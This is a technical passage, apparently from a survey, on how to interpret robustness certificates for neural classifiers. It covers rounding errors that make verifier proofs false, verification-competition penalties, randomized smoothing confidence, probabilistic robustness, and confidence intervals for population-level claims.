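The loss is small except on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy falls by more than half before the measurements recover part of the loss. On CIFAR-10, the allowance for rounding was on average 1.09 times Lε, the allowance for the perturbation itself. For the 62-class character classifier, which has the same architecture, it was only 0.08 times Lε. Murray attributes the difference to CIFAR-10 images having a much larger norm relative to the certified radius.

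The attack found no false certificates on the untampered network at this radius, so many of the lost certificates may well have been true. The lower figure for CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't mean the network is less robust than it seemed.

### What the competition penalties count

The 2026 verification competition offers a broader test of verifiers. Ladner and colleagues list, for each verifier, the number of tasks it settled and the number of results penalized because they were incorrect or lacked a counterexample. The last column of the table below gives a worst-case figure, the share of the verifier's claimed proofs that would be false if every penalty was for a false proof.

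| Verifier | Tasks settled | Of which proofs | Incorrect results (or missing counterexamples) | Worst-case share of proofs refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1 | 0.05% |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 0 | 0% |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 0 | 0% |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 94 | 5.4% |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 683 | 58 | 7.8% |

A verifier gets a penalty both for a false proof and for claiming a counterexample without supplying a valid one, so these figures don't measure the rate of false proofs. The entrant Agate received 955 penalties, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug had corrupted its counterexamples.

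The published totals don't show whether NeuralSAT's penalties were for false proofs or failed counterexamples. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on SafeNLP, a benchmark of 1,080 sentence-classification tasks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each found counterexamples for 662 of those tasks and proofs for the other 418. NeuralSAT supplied valid counterexamples for 573 tasks, which leaves 89 where it could have claimed a false proof. False proofs could therefore account for all 86 penalties, but so could failed counterexamples.

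The penalties can also miss false proofs, because a proof counts as wrong only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of 200 tasks for small vision transformers, the entrant ACT got credit for 200 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed images for which an attack found adversarial examples, and they warn that this version may not reveal unsound verifiers. No verifier found a counterexample, so the results barely test ACT's 77 extra proofs, though these may all be right.

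The scoring can be lenient. SobolBox samples inputs and optimises over them, and its developer calls its "proved" verdicts high-confidence but unsound. It still received credit for 204 proofs and only two penalties.

### Tasks with known answers

Edoardo Manino's benchmark SAT ReLU avoids this problem because the correct verdicts are known in advance. Ladner and colleagues describe how he generated 100 logical formulas and turned each into a ReLU network with one input per variable. Fifty of the formulas are satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true.

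Each input can take any value from 0 to 1. The first output reaches 1 when the inputs satisfy the formula, and the second is positive if any input is neither 0 nor 1. The verifier has to decide whether any combination of inputs makes the first output at least 1 while the second stays at or below 0. Such a combination exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so 50 tasks have a counterexample and 50 have a proof.

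Four verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, answered all 100 of the benchmark's instances correctly, while SuperSimple received 14 penalties. A benchmark like this can expose bugs, but a perfect score on it is weak evidence that a verifier is correct on other networks. NeuralSAT, for example, received 94 penalties in total, all on other benchmarks.

SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, tests a different weakness. Some of its 60 tasks contain planted counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find, so a verifier's false proof can be detected even if no other tool finds the counterexample. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on this benchmark, and NeuralSAT received eight.

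### When a counterexample is valid

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. If two verifiers give conflicting results, the one that reports a counterexample must supply a valid one. Kaulen and colleagues also report this rule for the 2025 competition. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the task's limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this tolerance changes the task, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct.

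In 2026 the organisers required the input to meet its limits exactly and ran the network on it in one fixed software environment. The outcome depended on the output:

- If the output met the conditions exactly, the counterexample earned full points and showed that any opposing proof was wrong.
- If it met them only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the counterexample still earned full points, but the organisers didn't use it to penalise opposing proofs.

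This protects verifiers from penalties over tiny numerical differences, but a false proof can go undetected if the only known counterexamples lie very close to the boundary. Ladner and colleagues add that their reference run itself uses floating-point arithmetic, so a borderline counterexample might be valid in one environment and invalid in another. In the toy network, the input 0.4 would be a valid counterexample on the three-digit machine but not in exact arithmetic.

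### Correcting the lower limit

If at most a share q of the V proofs are false, at least V(1 − q) of them are true. The limits on test-set robust accuracy become

$$\frac{V(1-q)}{n}\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy on the test set}\;\le\;\frac{V+U}{n}.$$

The upper limit doesn't change, because false proofs can only mean that fewer points are robust. The limit still requires the counterexamples to be valid on the network as it runs, which the assessor can check directly.

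For the CIFAR-10 network CNN-7 from the previous section, the lower limit of 66.04% falls to about 65.4% if up to 1% of the proofs are false, and to about 62.5% if up to 5.4% are false. The assessor should state q, the assumed maximum share of false proofs, with the result, because the corrected figure depends on an estimate about the verifier as well as on the proofs.

A value of q from a competition may not hold for another model. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on SafeNLP, and nnenum 54 of its 58, so both error rates depend heavily on which tasks the organisers included. α,β-CROWN received no penalties on the benchmark that includes CNN-7, but it produced only 27 proofs there. If each proof had a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, all 27 would still be correct about a quarter of the time.

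Murray's tampered networks are stronger evidence against transferring q. The certifier, architecture, test images and radius were the same, and the margins were nearly identical. Yet the attack refuted 7.9% of certificates on the tampered CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with none on the original. The certifier's output would not have warned an assessor who had measured q on the original network.

An assessor can instead test the proofs for the model under review by running the network in the deployed system's arithmetic and attacking the proved points. Each successful attack reveals a false proof. But the share of proofs refuted this way is only a lower bound on q, and the formula needs an upper bound, which the assessor still has to argue for even if the attack finds nothing.

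### Ways to reduce the risk of false proofs

Running a second verifier helps when the two disagree, because a valid counterexample shows which one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both verifiers may make the same mistake. For instance, SuperSimple uses the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN, and many otherwise separate verifiers assume exact arithmetic. Requiring both verifiers to prove each point robust also lowers certified accuracy, because points that only one can prove no longer count.

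A verifier can also write out its proof so that a simpler, separate program can check it. The assessor then has to trust only the checker, not the much more complicated search that found the proof. Ladner and colleagues call requiring such proofs a long-term goal, so the competition doesn't yet require them for "proved" verdicts.

A formally verified certifier can still issue false certificates for a running network if its proof assumes exact arithmetic. The formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues issued certificates that were correct for the network computed in exact arithmetic, but Murray refuted some of them for the network as it runs, in floating-point arithmetic.

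Verifiers that account for rounding address this directly, but they often prove much less. Murray compared the new check with ERAN, an older verifier that also allows for rounding. ERAN's certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network fell from 41.26% to 3.00% in float32, even in a configuration that undercounted the rounding errors. In float16, a format with fewer digits, neither method certified any inputs.

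General-purpose program verifiers can also model floating-point arithmetic, but someone must first translate the network into C. Murray reports that a 2025 benchmark of such C programs by Manino and colleagues includes networks of up to 170,000 parameters, but that the verifiers solve few of its tasks.

Even claims of floating-point soundness have conditions. PyRAT's developers claimed it without restriction in the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, but in 2026 they limited the claim to runs on a CPU. Murray machine-checked the theory behind the new certifier, but not the roughly 2,000 lines of Python that implement it.

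Murray's main theory also assumes a standard form of rounding. Some software, including TensorFlow in float32, instead replaces extremely small numbers with zero, so Murray ran the networks in other software. The theory doesn't yet cover operations that the hardware fuses into one step, or code written for a particular chip. To rely on such a certificate, an assessor therefore has to check that the deployed software and hardware round numbers as the proof assumes.

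## Certificates that rest on random sampling

Verifiers work less well on larger networks, and most of their proofs assume exact arithmetic. Randomized smoothing largely avoids both problems by certifying a different classifier, one that takes a vote over many noisy runs of the network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) applied it to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that other certification methods could not handle at the time. However, each certificate holds only at a stated confidence level.

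### From noisy copies to a radius

The method starts with an ordinary classifier f, called the base network. It adds Gaussian noise to the input, meaning an independent random amount for each input value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to such a noisy copy:

$$g(x)=\text{the label } c \text{ with the highest } P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

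Suppose f answers "cat" on noisy copies of x with probability p, where p is above one half. If an attacker shifts x by δ, the distribution of noisy copies shifts by δ too. When δ is small, the old and new distributions overlap heavily, so the probability of "cat" can't fall far.

Cohen and colleagues calculate how far it can fall. Of all the base classifiers with the same p at x, the one that loses the most has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. Even that classifier still answers "cat" with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. This stays above one half, and g therefore keeps its answer, for every δ with an ℓ2 norm below

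$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The proof assumes nothing about f, so f can be the network as it runs on a computer, including its rounding errors. However, the noise must be Gaussian, and a computer only approximates this because it rounds when generating and adding the noise.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies (100 in the paper) and take the most frequent answer as the candidate.
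2. Run f on n new noisy copies (100,000 in the paper) and count how often the candidate comes up.
3. From that count, compute a Clopper–Pearson lower limit for p. This is a standard limit for a proportion, and it exceeds the true p with probability at most α.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the candidate and the radius R calculated from the limit. Otherwise abstain.

The procedure needs one sample to pick the leading label and a separate one to set its limit. When two labels are almost equally likely, either could lead by luck, so using the same draws for both steps could double the risk of an overstated limit. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) uses the same two-sample procedure to certify perceptual hashes (codes for matching near-identical images).

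If all n draws agree, the lower limit is α^(1/n). With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the limit is about 0.99993 and the radius is about 3.8σ. The table shows the radius for other counts.

| Draws that agree, out of 100,000 | Lower limit for p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 2.29σ |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 1.26σ |
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.24σ |
| 50,300 | 0.498 | none (abstain) |

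The first row gives the largest radius that 100,000 draws can certify, which is 3.81σ even if f gives the same answer everywhere. Certifying 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous draws, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

An assessor can also use the ceiling to check published figures. A summary table in Cohen and colleagues' paper lists 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 for a classifier with σ = 0.5, but the ceiling for that σ is 1.91. The paper's detailed results give the 19% for σ = 1.0, which must be right.

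"Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" reports a best ImageNet certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, from a classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. That radius doesn't cover changing all 150,528 colour values in a 224 × 224 photograph by one step on the 0–255 scale, because the total ℓ2 change would be about 1.52.

### What α means over a test set

The error rate α applies to one run of the procedure on one input. With α = 0.001, each run has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a false certificate. If an assessor runs the procedure on 500 inputs and it certifies all of them, the expected number of false certificates is at most 500 × 0.001 = 0.5.

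The chance that at least one certificate is false is at most the sum of the individual chances (the union bound), which is 500 × 0.001 = 0.5. If the noise draws for different inputs are independent, the limit falls to 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.39. Under either limit, the assessor cannot say with much confidence that all 500 certificates are true.

For 95% confidence in all 500 certificates together, the assessor needs α = 0.05/500 = 0.0001. This lowers the ceiling on the radius only from 3.81σ to 3.74σ. For a test set of 10,000 images, α would have to be 0.000005, and the ceiling would still be 3.67σ. Because the reduction is so small, there is little reason to omit this correction when a claim depends on every certificate.

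α bounds the expected share of false certificates among all inputs tested, not among those certified. If a smoothed classifier is not robust at any of 1,000 inputs, the procedure might still return one false certificate, and then 100% of the reported certificates would be false. An assessor who runs the procedure ten times on an input that is hard to certify and keeps the best result raises the risk of a false certificate for that input to as much as 10α.

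*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026), which certifies whole runs of a control system, guards against this by fixing the sampling plan and the event to be certified before drawing any samples.

Cohen and colleagues qualify their own figures in a similar spirit. They call the 49% an "approximate" certified accuracy, because some of the certificates behind it may be false. The quantity they want is the smoothed classifier's robust accuracy on the test set. If A is the approximate figure and m is the number of test inputs, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

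$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(A-\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha(1-\alpha)\ln(1/\rho)}{m}}-\frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{3m}\right).$$

For A = 49%, m = 500 and α = ρ = 0.001, the right-hand side is 48.0%. The paper treats the difference as negligible and reports the uncorrected figures.

The correction limits how many certificates are false without showing which ones. That is enough for a claim about the share of robust test images, so α = 0.001 is fine for that purpose. It also has a firmer basis than the correction for false proofs in the previous section, where the assessor had to assume an error rate for the verifier. Here the error rate follows from the sampling, provided the code is right. (How well 500 images represent the population is a separate uncertainty, which the next section covers.)

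### The certificate belongs to the smoothed classifier

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, and the base classifier f may be much less robust. In their survey of verification methods, Li and colleagues accordingly list smoothed networks as a separate kind of system from ordinary networks.

A toy example, adapted from a construction in Cohen and colleagues' appendix, shows how much the base classifier f and the smoothed classifier g can differ. The input is a single number, σ is 1, and f answers B between −0.5 and 0.5 and A everywhere else. At x = 0.6, both classifiers answer A. Because f answers A on about 67.5% of noisy copies, g has a certified radius of about 0.45, but f switches to B at 0.5, which is 0.1 away. At x = 0, f answers B while g answers A.

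If a team certifies the smoothed classifier g but deploys only the base classifier f, the certified claim no longer holds. Deploying f alone is tempting because smoothing is slow. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for a prediction from 100 noisy copies and 110 seconds for a certificate from 100,000. An assessor should check that the deployed system adds the noise, takes the vote and uses the same σ, because a different σ defines a different smoothed classifier.

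Even a system that votes over noisy copies of the input only estimates the smoothed classifier g, because the number of copies is finite. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure has its own error rate α, which limits the chance that it returns a label other than g's. For one attacked version of a certified input, this risk adds to the risk that the certificate is wrong. With α = 0.001 for both procedures, the chance that the attacker gets a different label is at most 0.2%. An attacker who can submit the same input 1,000 times gets a fresh vote each time, and might expect up to one wrong label from sampling error alone.

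### Abstentions

An abstention during certification counts against certified accuracy, just as a point that a verifier leaves unresolved does. *Robust Privacy* (2026) reports abstentions explicitly because suppressing them would overstate the guarantee. When it tests attacks, however, it makes the classifier always return a label, since an attack could otherwise fail only because the classifier abstained.

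The deployed system can abstain too if no label has a clear enough lead in the vote. Cohen and colleagues measured how often this happened on ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies per prediction | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Most of the abstentions with 100 copies fell on images that g misclassified, so they lowered accuracy only slightly. These rates are for ordinary images, however, and Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can force abstentions with perturbations inside the certified radius.

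Suppose an input has a certified radius of exactly σ, and an attacker moves it by 0.9σ. The answer of g stays the same, but in the worst case the share of noisy copies that get that answer falls to Φ(0.1), or 54%. With 100 copies and one rival label, the system needs at least 67 votes for a label before it answers, so it would abstain more than 99% of the time. With 10,000 copies, it would almost never abstain.

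An assessor who needs the system to give an answer can certify a smaller radius. Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring the top label to win by some margin at the perturbed input, and *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* similarly replaces the threshold of one half with a chosen target probability q. This shrinks the radius by σΦ⁻¹(q). With 100 copies, a q of about 0.77 makes the system answer at least 99% of the time and shrinks the radius by 0.74σ. If σ is 0.25, a certificate with radius 0.5 then guarantees that answer rate only within about 0.31.

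Whether abstaining is safe depends on how the rest of the system responds. Passing the input to a person may be fine for a content filter but not for a vehicle at a junction. Cullen and colleagues argue that a missing certificate may be the only reliable, actionable information that certification offers, which is a good reason to log abstentions during deployment. They also warn that certificates can help an attacker by showing where adversarial examples cannot exist, so only trusted users should see them.

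### When only a share of perturbations is safe

The same draws also support a claim about the base network. If all 100,000 agree, then with 99.9% confidence, f gives that answer on at least 99.993% of Gaussian perturbations of x. This is a claim about probabilistic robustness, which *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) defines as the probability that a random perturbation does not fool the classifier. The paper traces the idea to Webb and colleagues (2018).

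Probabilistic robustness is weaker than local robustness because it allows exceptions. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, define both by giving each output a safety level, with negative levels for unsafe outputs. The deterministic robustness level is the lowest safety level that any possible input produces. The probabilistic robustness level is the highest safety level that the output reaches with at least a chosen probability, such as 99.99%, and it can be positive even when the deterministic level is negative.

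An early method of this kind comes from Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*. They start with a verifier such as CROWN, which bounds the margin from below by a linear function of the input. Suppose this bound equals μ at x and changes by aᵢ per unit of change in input value i. In the worst case every change works against the network, so a proof at radius ε in the ℓ∞ norm needs

$$\mu>\varepsilon\sum_i|a_i|.$$

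If the changes are instead independent, random and symmetric around zero, they mostly cancel out. Weng and colleagues use a standard inequality (Hoeffding's) to show that the bound is then positive with probability at least

$$1-\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\varepsilon^2\sum_i a_i^2}\right).$$

For 784 pixels with equal weights a, a worst-case proof requires μ to exceed 784aε, while a 99.99% guarantee requires only about 120aε. The gain in radius is smaller than this suggests because the linear bounds loosen as ε grows. On a small digit classifier, the average radius was 0.0316 for the worst-case proof and 0.0556 for the 99.99% guarantee, which is 76% larger. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the increase was only 11%. Both comparisons use averages over ten images.

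Lowering the guarantee below 99.99% hardly increased the radius. On the digit classifier, a guarantee of just 5% gave a radius of 0.0582. Loose bounds therefore seem to limit the method more than the number of harmful perturbations does.

Weng and colleagues call the 99.99% a confidence level, and their abstract describes it as the probability that no perturbation within the radius can change the prediction. Their theorem proves something weaker: at least a certain share of random perturbations, drawn from a stated distribution, leave the prediction unchanged. By contrast, the 99.9% in a smoothing certificate is the confidence that no perturbation within the radius changes g's prediction.

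### Why 99.99% doesn't stop an attacker

In the 784-pixel example, suppose the margin is exactly linear and equals 120aε at x. At least 99.99% of random perturbations leave the answer unchanged, because random changes to the pixels almost never line up in the harmful direction. An attacker can deliberately move every pixel in that direction, and then needs to move each one by only about 0.15ε to change the answer.

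Cohen and colleagues show that a linear classifier with two labels keeps its answer under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ with probability Φ(d/σ), where d is the input's distance to the decision boundary. If that probability is 99.99%, the boundary is 3.72σ away. In a photograph with 150,528 colour values, a typical noise perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 388σ, but an attacker can change the answer with a perturbation less than 1% as long if it points directly toward the boundary.

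An attacker doesn't need to know which direction to perturb the input. If one random perturbation in 10,000 changes the model's answer, an attacker who tries 10,000 of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works.

The weaker property can be enough when nobody chooses the perturbation. Weng and colleagues mention errors from quantization (rounding data to fewer digits), input preprocessing and background noise. Anderson and Sojoudi argue that random uncertainty often describes reality better than the worst case does. The assessor then has to judge whether the failure rate is acceptable. If a camera takes 30 frames a second with fresh noise in each, a failure rate of one in 10,000 means a wrong answer about every five and a half minutes.

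The assumed distribution also has to match the disturbances that occur in use. Weng and colleagues' formula above treats changes to different pixels as independent, which may be reasonable for sensor noise. A change in lighting shifts many pixel values in the same direction, so the changes don't cancel out and the 99.99% figure doesn't apply.

Recent work tries to relax these requirements. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate of the risk when the distribution of perturbations is unknown. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, treat the network as a black box and estimate an upper bound on its mean squared error over a data set under a given amount of noise. Their bound holds with high probability, but because it applies to an average, it can be low even when the network makes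 very large errors on a few inputs.

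## From a test sample to the population it came from

Every figure so far describes only the tested inputs. When α,β-CROWN certifies 6,028 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for Wide CNN-7, an assessor cannot be certain from that result whether it would certify the next image. The assessor can still draw conclusions about the population if the test images are a random sample from it.

### One yes/no outcome per input

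Give each test input a 1 if the network classifies it correctly and the verifier proves local robustness there, and a 0 otherwise. A timeout counts as 0. Suppose the inputs are independent random draws from the population, and nobody changed the network, the radius or the verifier's settings after seeing them. Then each input scores 1 with the same probability p, which is the certified accuracy in the population. The number of ones, V, follows a binomial distribution:

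$$P(V=k)=\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

The share V/n estimates p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). If p is 60%, the standard deviation is 4.9 percentage points for 100 inputs and 0.49 for 10,000.

Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy as a probability over the population and describe the certified share of a test set as a lower bound on it. Sampling error can push that share above the population's robust accuracy. If the robust accuracy in the population were 58% and the verifier reached a verdict on every input, more than a third of random samples of 100 inputs would show a certified accuracy of 60% or higher.

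### Turning a count into limits

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest limits. Whatever p is,

$$P\left(\left|\tfrac{V}{n}-p\right|\ge t\right)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40/(2n)), or about 1.36/√n. This margin doesn't depend on V, so an assessor can choose the sample size before verifying anything. At 95% confidence, a margin of five percentage points requires 738 inputs, and a margin of one point requires about 18,400.

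The Clopper–Pearson method, which also set the limits for noisy votes in randomized smoothing, uses the binomial distribution itself. Its lower limit is the value of p at which V or more successes would have only a 2.5% chance. Its upper limit is the value at which V or fewer would have only a 2.5% chance:

$$\sum_{k=V}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{n-k}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{V}\binom{n}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{n-k}=0.025.$$

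| Correct and certified | Hoeffding, 95% | Clopper–Pearson, 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 46.4–73.6% | 49.7–69.7% |
| 6,028 of 10,000 | 58.9–61.6% | 59.3–61.2% |
| 100 of 100 (lower limit only) | at least 87.8% | at least 97.0% |

The last row puts the whole 5% error on one side, so the Clopper–Pearson limit solves pⁿ = 0.05.

*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval always lies inside the Hoeffding interval. The Clopper–Pearson interval is still conservative. According to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), it contains the true value at least as often as its stated confidence level, and is often wider than necessary. The textbook interval, V/n ± 1.96 standard errors, doesn't guarantee this coverage and is unreliable near 100%. For 100 successes in 100 trials, its width is zero,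 which would put p at exactly 100%.

The choice of method matters most for small samples. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) certifies prompts against random typos and formatting changes, then uses a Hoeffding bound to extend the result to the population. It samples 200 examples for each task and holds back 30 of them for this bound. With 30 examples, a one-sided Hoeffding limit is 22 percentage points below the observed share. If 17 of the 30 have certificates (57%), the Hoeffding limit is 34%, whereas Clopper–Pearson gives 40%.

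In randomized smoothing, sampling the test images usually adds more uncertainty than sampling the noise. Cohen and colleagues reported 49% certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images, and correcting for false certificates lowered this only to 48.0%. The reported 49% is 245 successes in 500, which gives a confidence interval of 44.5–53.5% for certified accuracy in the population. False certificates can inflate the population figure by at most α, here 0.1 percentage points, so the lower limit for robust accuracy is 44.4%.

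### What the premises rule out

Observations are often not independent when the data come in clusters. Suppose a test set has 10,000 video frames from 100 short clips, and the frames in a clip nearly always share the same outcome. The assessor then has only about 100 independent observations, so a certified accuracy of 60% on the test set supports a range of roughly 50–70% for the population. A range calculated as if all 10,000 frames were independent would be much too narrow.

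The network also has to be chosen without using the test results. If a developer trains several networks and keeps the one that scores best on the test set, that score is partly luck. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by using separate examples to adjust the model, test it and calculate the population guarantee.

Only some claims require the verification procedure to be fixed before testing. If an assessor tunes the verifier on the test images until it finds more proofs, the extra proofs are valid, but the verifier may do less well on new images, so V/n is no longer a fair estimate of certified accuracy in the population. This matters if the deployed system will try to certify each input as it arrives.

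The lower limit for robust accuracy, however, remains valid after the tuning. Let S be the number of test inputs at which the network is correct and robust. S depends only on the network, the radius and the sample. If the proofs are correct, V can't exceed S, however the assessor found them, so a limit calculated from V is never higher than the one calculated from S. The assessor may spend extra time on any unresolved point, as long as nobody drops an input or changes the network or radius because of the results.

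### Adding the unresolved points

For the same reason, S lies between V and V + U, where U is the number of correctly classified points that the verifier left unresolved. The assessor can take the Clopper–Pearson lower limit for V and the upper limit for V + U:

$$p_L(V)\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy in the population}\;\le\;p_U(V+U).$$

Each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 95% confidence. If no complete verifier is available, the number of inputs that survive an attack can replace V + U, since *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses the share of such inputs as the upper bound on the test set.

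For Wide CNN-7, Ladner and colleagues report 6,028 proofs and 1,433 timeouts. If all the timeouts are treated as correctly classified images, the lower limit on robust accuracy in the population comes from the 6,028 proofs, and the upper limit from the 7,461 proofs and timeouts combined. These limits are 59.3% and 75.5%. Allowing for up to 1% false proofs would reduce the lower limit to 58.7%.

The table keeps the shares of proofs and timeouts about the same and changes only the size of the test set.

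| Test images | Range for robust accuracy in the population | Width | Due to unresolved points | Due to sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49.7–82.3% | 32.5 points | 14.0 | 18.5 |
| 1,000 | 57.2–77.3% | 20.1 points | 14.3 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 59.3–75.5% | 16.1 points | 14.3 | 1.8 |
| 100,000 | 60.0–74.9% | 14.9 points | 14.3 | 0.6 |

Testing more images narrows only the part of the range that comes from sampling. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 images would narrow the range by about 1.2 points, but the timeouts alone would take about 166 days of computing on one machine. Settling about 125 of the 1,433 open images would narrow it by the same amount. With 100 images, sampling is the larger problem, and the assessor would do better to test more images than to wait for verdicts on 14 hard images.

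Sampling error also affects comparisons between networks. At 8/255, CNN-7's certified accuracy is 0.89 points higher than the wide network's. If the two networks had been tested on separate random samples of 10,000 images, the 95% margin on that difference would be about 1.3 points, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

Because both networks were tested on the same images, the assessor can use a more sensitive test, which counts the images certified for exactly one of the two networks. If there are fewer than about 2,060 such images, a lead of 89 is more than chance would usually produce. The published totals don't include that count, which is a good reason to publish the result for every image.

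### Sample sizes for rare failures

Safety claims often concern very small failure rates. Here, a failure is any input that the network misclassifies or the verifier doesn't certify. If n random inputs produce no failures, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Inputs needed with no failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
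| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses the same 3/n rule for software and takes one in a billion as its example threshold. Hoeffding's inequality is almost useless here because it would require about 1.5 trillion inputs to rule out a failure rate of one in a million.

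Verifying three million inputs at one second each takes 35 days on one machine, which is feasible, but verifying them all without a failure is much harder. A single failure raises the required number of inputs to about 4.7 million, and two raise it to about 6.3 million. Every timeout counts as a failure here, and the lowest timeout rate among Ladner and colleagues' six networks was 1.32%. At that rate, no amount of further testing could support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1.3%.

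The labels have to be accurate too. If people mislabel one image in 10,000, three million images contain about 300 wrong labels. Most of these would make correct predictions look like failures, and some would hide real failures.

Combining proofs with sampling can reduce the number of samples an assessor needs. If a proof rules out failures outside some region, and inputs fall inside that region with probability w, then the overall failure rate is w times the failure rate inside the region, so the assessor needs to sample only there. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses this approach. With w = 0.001, claiming a failure rate of at most one in a billion takes about three million samples from the region, instead of three billion from the whole population.

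Mangal (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposes a similar approach for robustness that must hold with a stated probability over the inputs. An approximate analysis first identifies regions where violations might occur. Importance sampling then draws more inputs from those regions and gives each one less weight to keep the estimate correct.

Both methods require the assessor to know the input distribution well enough to calculate w or the weights, and to draw new inputs from a chosen region. This is realistic for a program with a few numerical inputs, but for photographs the assessor usually has only a set of examples. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* adds that if the distribution is estimated, the final guarantee must include the uncertainty in that estimate, and leaves this extension to future work.

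### Ten networks that differ only in their seed

A confidence interval for one network gives no information about another network trained with the same recipe. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) measures how much such networks differ. A seed is the number that determines a program's random choices, such as a network's initial weights.

Le and Cao trained ten small networks with different seeds on the MNIST handwritten digits, and ten more to recognise frost in images of the surface of Mars. They stopped training each network once its test accuracy reached 99.4% for the digits or 84% for the frost images. They ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test inputs at several ℓ∞ radii, with a limit of five minutes per input, and counted how many inputs it proved robust.

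| Images | Radius | Mean certified share | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 points |
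| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points for MNIST and 0.198 for the frost images. Le and Cao stress the contrast with the variation in certified shares, but their stopping rule exaggerates it. Every network stopped training soon after its test accuracy passed the same threshold, which left the accuracies little room to differ but did not constrain the certified shares in the same way.

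Sampling 100 inputs at random produces a standard deviation of at most 5 points, so the random choice of images can't explain the MNIST figure of 28.9. The gap between the best and worst networks was 83 points.

The choice of radius is part of the explanation. The mean certified share falls by about 30 points for each 0.001 added to the radius, so two networks whose robustness limits differ by 0.001 can have very different certified shares at a radius of 0.007.

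The frost results are weaker evidence. At five of the six radii, the standard deviation is between 4.9 and 6.3 points, which is not much more than could arise on 100 images if the networks were equally robust in the population. The standard deviation clearly exceeds that level only at radius 0.0009.

### What the seeds do and don't undermine

Le and Cao compare these spreads with the improvements in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reports a confidence interval. Each paper's largest improvement falls between 2.04 and 9.85 points. Le and Cao conclude that such improvements are unconvincing, because a different seed could produce a change of the same size.

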